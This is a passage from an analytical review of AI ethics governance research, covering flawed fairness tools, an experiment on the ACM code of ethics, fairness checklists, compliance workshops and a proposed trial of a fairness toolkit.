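Some official tools recommend unsuitable measures. *Risky Analysis* (Kaye and Dixon, 2023), a report for the non-profit World Privacy Forum, reviewed tools that governments and international organisations use or promote. Seven of the 18 tools (more than 38%) mentioned, recommended or included at least one of three measures that researchers had found problematic for some uses. The total of 18 comes from VentureBeat's *Many AI governance tools include faulty AI fixes, report finds*. At least 12 items in the OECD's catalogue had the same problem.

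One of their examples is the four-fifths rule. Under the American hiring guidelines it comes from, a gap smaller than the rule's threshold can still count as discrimination, and a larger one sometimes doesn't. But programmers have coded the rule as a fixed threshold, and some tools apply it outside hiring and outside the United States.

Suppose a fraud model flags 5% of one group and 8% of another. If the software compares the shares of people flagged, the ratio is 5/8, or 0.63, and the model fails. The same model passes easily if the software compares the shares not flagged, because that ratio is 92/95, or 0.97. A team that accepts the default setting may never learn that it could have chosen the other comparison.

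The 38% includes tools that only mention a measure, which is less serious than building it in. The sample is also small, at 18 tools. But a small company has good reason to trust a tool with a government's name on it, and would probably not look for this kind of mistake.

### An experiment with a code of ethics

The ACM intends its code of ethics to serve as a basis for ethical decisions. *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) tested whether the code changes such decisions among 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers. Participants imagined joining a company as lead developer. The researchers told about half of them, chosen at random, that the company's culture was based on strong ethical standards. They told the others that it was based on the ACM code, and showed them a short version.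 Everyone then chose between two actions, or "unsure", in the same 11 situations.

The code made no statistically significant difference in any situation, for students or professionals. In one situation, a developer could copy data to a personal hard drive to keep working at home. Five of the 49 professionals who saw the code would have done so, compared with six of the 56 who hadn't seen it. Another situation resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which cars ran cleanly only when they detected an emissions test. Of the professionals who saw the code, 43% were willing to build test-evading software, compared with 38% of those who hadn't.

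This is weaker evidence against codes than it sounds. With two groups of about 50 people, a study has roughly an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 76% in the share who choose an action, but only about a one in six chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 60%. The control group had just read that its employer valued strong ethical standards, so the experiment compared the code with a general appeal to ethics. All the participants were predicting their own behaviour, without pressure from a real manager.

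McNamara and colleagues also tested whether people who know about a real scandal choose differently. Nineteen students mentioned the Volkswagen scandal afterwards, and none of them would have built the test-evading software, while 12 of the other 44 would have. Students who follow the news may differ in other ways, so knowing about the scandal may not explain their choice. Showing the story to a random half of the next class would be an easy way to find out.

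### Checklists and workshops inside organisations

A checklist is more specific than a code, but a team can fill it in without changing anything. Madaio, Stark and colleagues (2020), in *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI*, designed a fairness checklist with 48 practitioners. They found that a checklist could turn improvised work into a regular process and strengthen the position of employees who already raised fairness problems. For example, an engineer at the ranking tool's supplier who wants a week to test scanned applications could point to an item on the list instead of asking for a favour. Madaio and colleagues also warned that the effect would depend on the organisation's culture. They didn't test whether products built with the checklist were fairer.

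*Engaged AI Governance* (Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos, 2026) describes a startup that makes training software for industrial workplaces, where Jarvers is the AI governance officer. The startup's products aren't high-risk under the EU AI Act, but its managers wanted to prepare. In November 2025, eight employees spent 90 minutes on 14 requirements drawn from the Act. They wrote down what they already did, suggested actions, and charted those actions by impact and effort.

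The developers valued requirements that helped users or themselves, and saw little point in those that mainly helped auditors. They already needed logs, which the Act requires, to investigate errors that customers reported, so one system could serve both purposes. They found that they already met some other requirements, such as telling users that they are dealing with AI. But they rated technical documentation, data governance and formal risk management as a lot of effort for little impact, and called the benefits of documentation beyond compliance "negligible".

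Outside assessors depend on the documents that the developers thought least useful. The company already had an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate for managing AI, but one of the actions after the workshop was to tell the team about the risk management process behind it.

After the workshop, some participants said they saw regulation less as a nuisance, but seven of the eight agreed that it competes with product improvements for time. This was a single workshop with no comparison group, run by the person responsible for compliance. The researchers followed up three of the resulting actions but didn't measure whether the product became better for its users.

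To study what happens when people are already committed to an ethical purpose, Do-Ngoc and Carmel (2026), in *Beyond the principle-practice gap*, interviewed 14 people who design or oversee AI systems used against human trafficking. The participants meant very different things by privacy. One organisation had built a chatbot for people who might be exploited. Because it assumed an abuser could be watching the user's screen, the chatbot has no accounts, doesn't collect IP addresses and includes a quick-exit button. An investigator cared about privacy law only as a duty to protect data already held, and would use any data that might expose exploitation.

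Participants didn't always act on the problems they noticed. One concluded that a tool for assessing the risk of forced labour required working closely with the people it would affect, but lacked the money and contacts to do this, and the prototype remained unfinished. Do-Ngoc and Carmel relied on participants' accounts and didn't observe the systems or interview survivors, so they can't say which approach to privacy protected people better.

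### The dispute over what is missing

The oldest explanation for why practice falls short of ethical guidelines is that developers lack methods for applying them. *Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems* (2019) reported that developers considered ethics important in principle but had no systematic way to act on it, and recommended that researchers build tools. If this explanation is right, practice should improve as tools become available.

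Practice has improved to some extent. The earlier studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed mostly describe improvised efforts by individual advocates. Many studies since 2023 describe routine fairness testing, and at some companies good documentation now counts towards employees' performance targets. But most of the studies involved different people, and laws and public attention changed over the same years, so better tools may not be the cause. Eight of the 15 professionals whom McCormack and colleagues interviewed still complained of a lack of tools for assessing AI, although hundreds existed. A plausible reason, suggested by Deng and colleagues, is that existing tools are seldom tailored to a particular product or way of working.

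Others think companies have methods but lack a reason to use them. Mittelstadt's point that AI developers answer to shareholders rather than to the people affected fits this view, and *On the Efficiency of Ethics as a Governing Tool for Artificial Intelligence* (2022) mentions the harsher suspicion that companies promote ethics to avoid regulation. If they are right, behaviour should change wherever ignoring a problem becomes expensive, even without new tools.

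The face-analysis companies that improved after a public audit are a good example. Privacy is another, since it had binding laws before most other AI principles did. It was developers' main concern in the early studies, and in Deng and colleagues' review it ranked first in all four surveys that compared practitioners' priorities. However, these surveys measured what people said mattered, not what their products did.

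Legal pressure can also produce little more than paperwork, and incentives seem to work best when somebody checks the result. Deng and colleagues found that companies in regulated fields such as finance and healthcare often made fairness testing a formal requirement but rarely assigned people with the skills to do it. Under New York's law on hiring tools, employers had both a simple formula and a legal duty, but few posted an audit.

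People inside companies may accept both diagnoses. Thirteen of McCormack and colleagues' 15 participants, including seven of the eight who wanted better assessment tools, complained that companies rush to introduce AI without properly considering the risks. Six described a conflict between fairness and profit, and five worried that fines were too low or didn't work.

A third group rejects the idea of a gap between principles and practices. Ruster and Davis, whom Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos quote, did fieldwork at three AI startups and concluded that the two are "integrated, nonlinear, and dynamically evolving". Do-Ngoc and Carmel agree that people work out what a principle means while dealing with particular data and users. If they are right, teams with equal commitment and the same tools will still build different things, as the anti-trafficking projects did. Their view also fits the startup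 that met a legal duty without thinking of it as compliance. But the anti-trafficking organisations also had different missions and funders, so incentives could explain some of the differences.

The third view is probably right about how requirements arise, but it is less helpful once a team has written one. If the supplier promises that its tool will miss fewer than 30% of suitable applicants and the tool misses 40%, there is a gap between the requirement and the result, however the team arrived at the 30%.

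On balance, the evidence for incentives is somewhat stronger than the evidence for tools, mainly because of the face-analysis audit. Neither is enough alone, and Amsterdam had plenty of both. None of these studies varied tools and incentives separately, as comparing them would require.

### A trial that would test a tool

Berman and colleagues recommend that evaluators begin with a theory of change, a series of if-then statements about how a tool is supposed to work. For a fairness toolkit used on a hiring system, the theory might be that if developers run the toolkit, they will see gaps between groups; if they see the gaps, they will change the system; and if they change the system, more suitable applicants from the worse-served group will reach a recruiter. A trial that measures every step can show which one fails.

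Here is one way to run it:

1. Pay 128 teams of three developers to spend a week building a ranking tool from the same old applications.
2. Give a random half of the teams the toolkit. Tell the other half to spend the same number of hours on fairness without it, so that extra attention can't explain the result.
3. Within each half, tell a random half of the teams that part of their pay depends on an independent fairness test.
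4. Test every finished tool on applications that no team has seen, using measures published in advance. The testers shouldn't know which teams had the toolkit.
5. Report how many teams gave up. A toolkit so tedious that the weakest teams quit would make the remaining tools look better.

The three diagnoses predict different results.

| Diagnosis | Toolkit only | Pay at stake only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
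| Methods are missing | Clear improvement | Little change | About the same as the toolkit only |
| Incentives are missing | Little change | Clear improvement | At least as good as pay only |
| Teams work out principles in practice | Results vary with how each team understands fairness | The same, though teams may aim for the test | Still wide variation |

The last row is the hardest to confirm from scores, so researchers should also interview the teams about what they thought "fair" meant.

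The number of teams comes from a standard approximation. For an 80% chance of detecting an improvement at the usual 5% level, each half of the trial needs

*n ≈ 16 / d²*

teams, where *d* is the average improvement divided by the standard deviation of the scores between teams. An improvement of half a standard deviation needs 16 / 0.25, or 64 teams in each half. Testing each tool on a million applications instead of 10,000 would make its score more precise, but wouldn't replace missing teams. Finding out whether the toolkit helps more when pay is at stake would take about four times as many teams for a difference of the same size.

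The basic version takes 1,920 days of work, or about €770,000 at €400 a day. That is expensive for an academic study but not much more than Amsterdam spent on one model it never adopted.

A paid week also leaves out most of what makes this work difficult, such as managers, sales targets and old code. A large company could run a second trial by giving the toolkit to a random half of its product teams now and to the others in six months. That would be more realistic but messier, since employees move between teams and the toolkit may change in the meantime.

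Choosing what to measure may be the hardest part. Berman and colleagues note that the field has no agreed measures of success, and that in education, a score can measure test-taking skill rather than learning. Teams using a fairness toolkit could similarly learn to improve the number it displays without making their system fairer. For the ranking tool, a better measure is how many suitable applicants from each group reach a recruiter.
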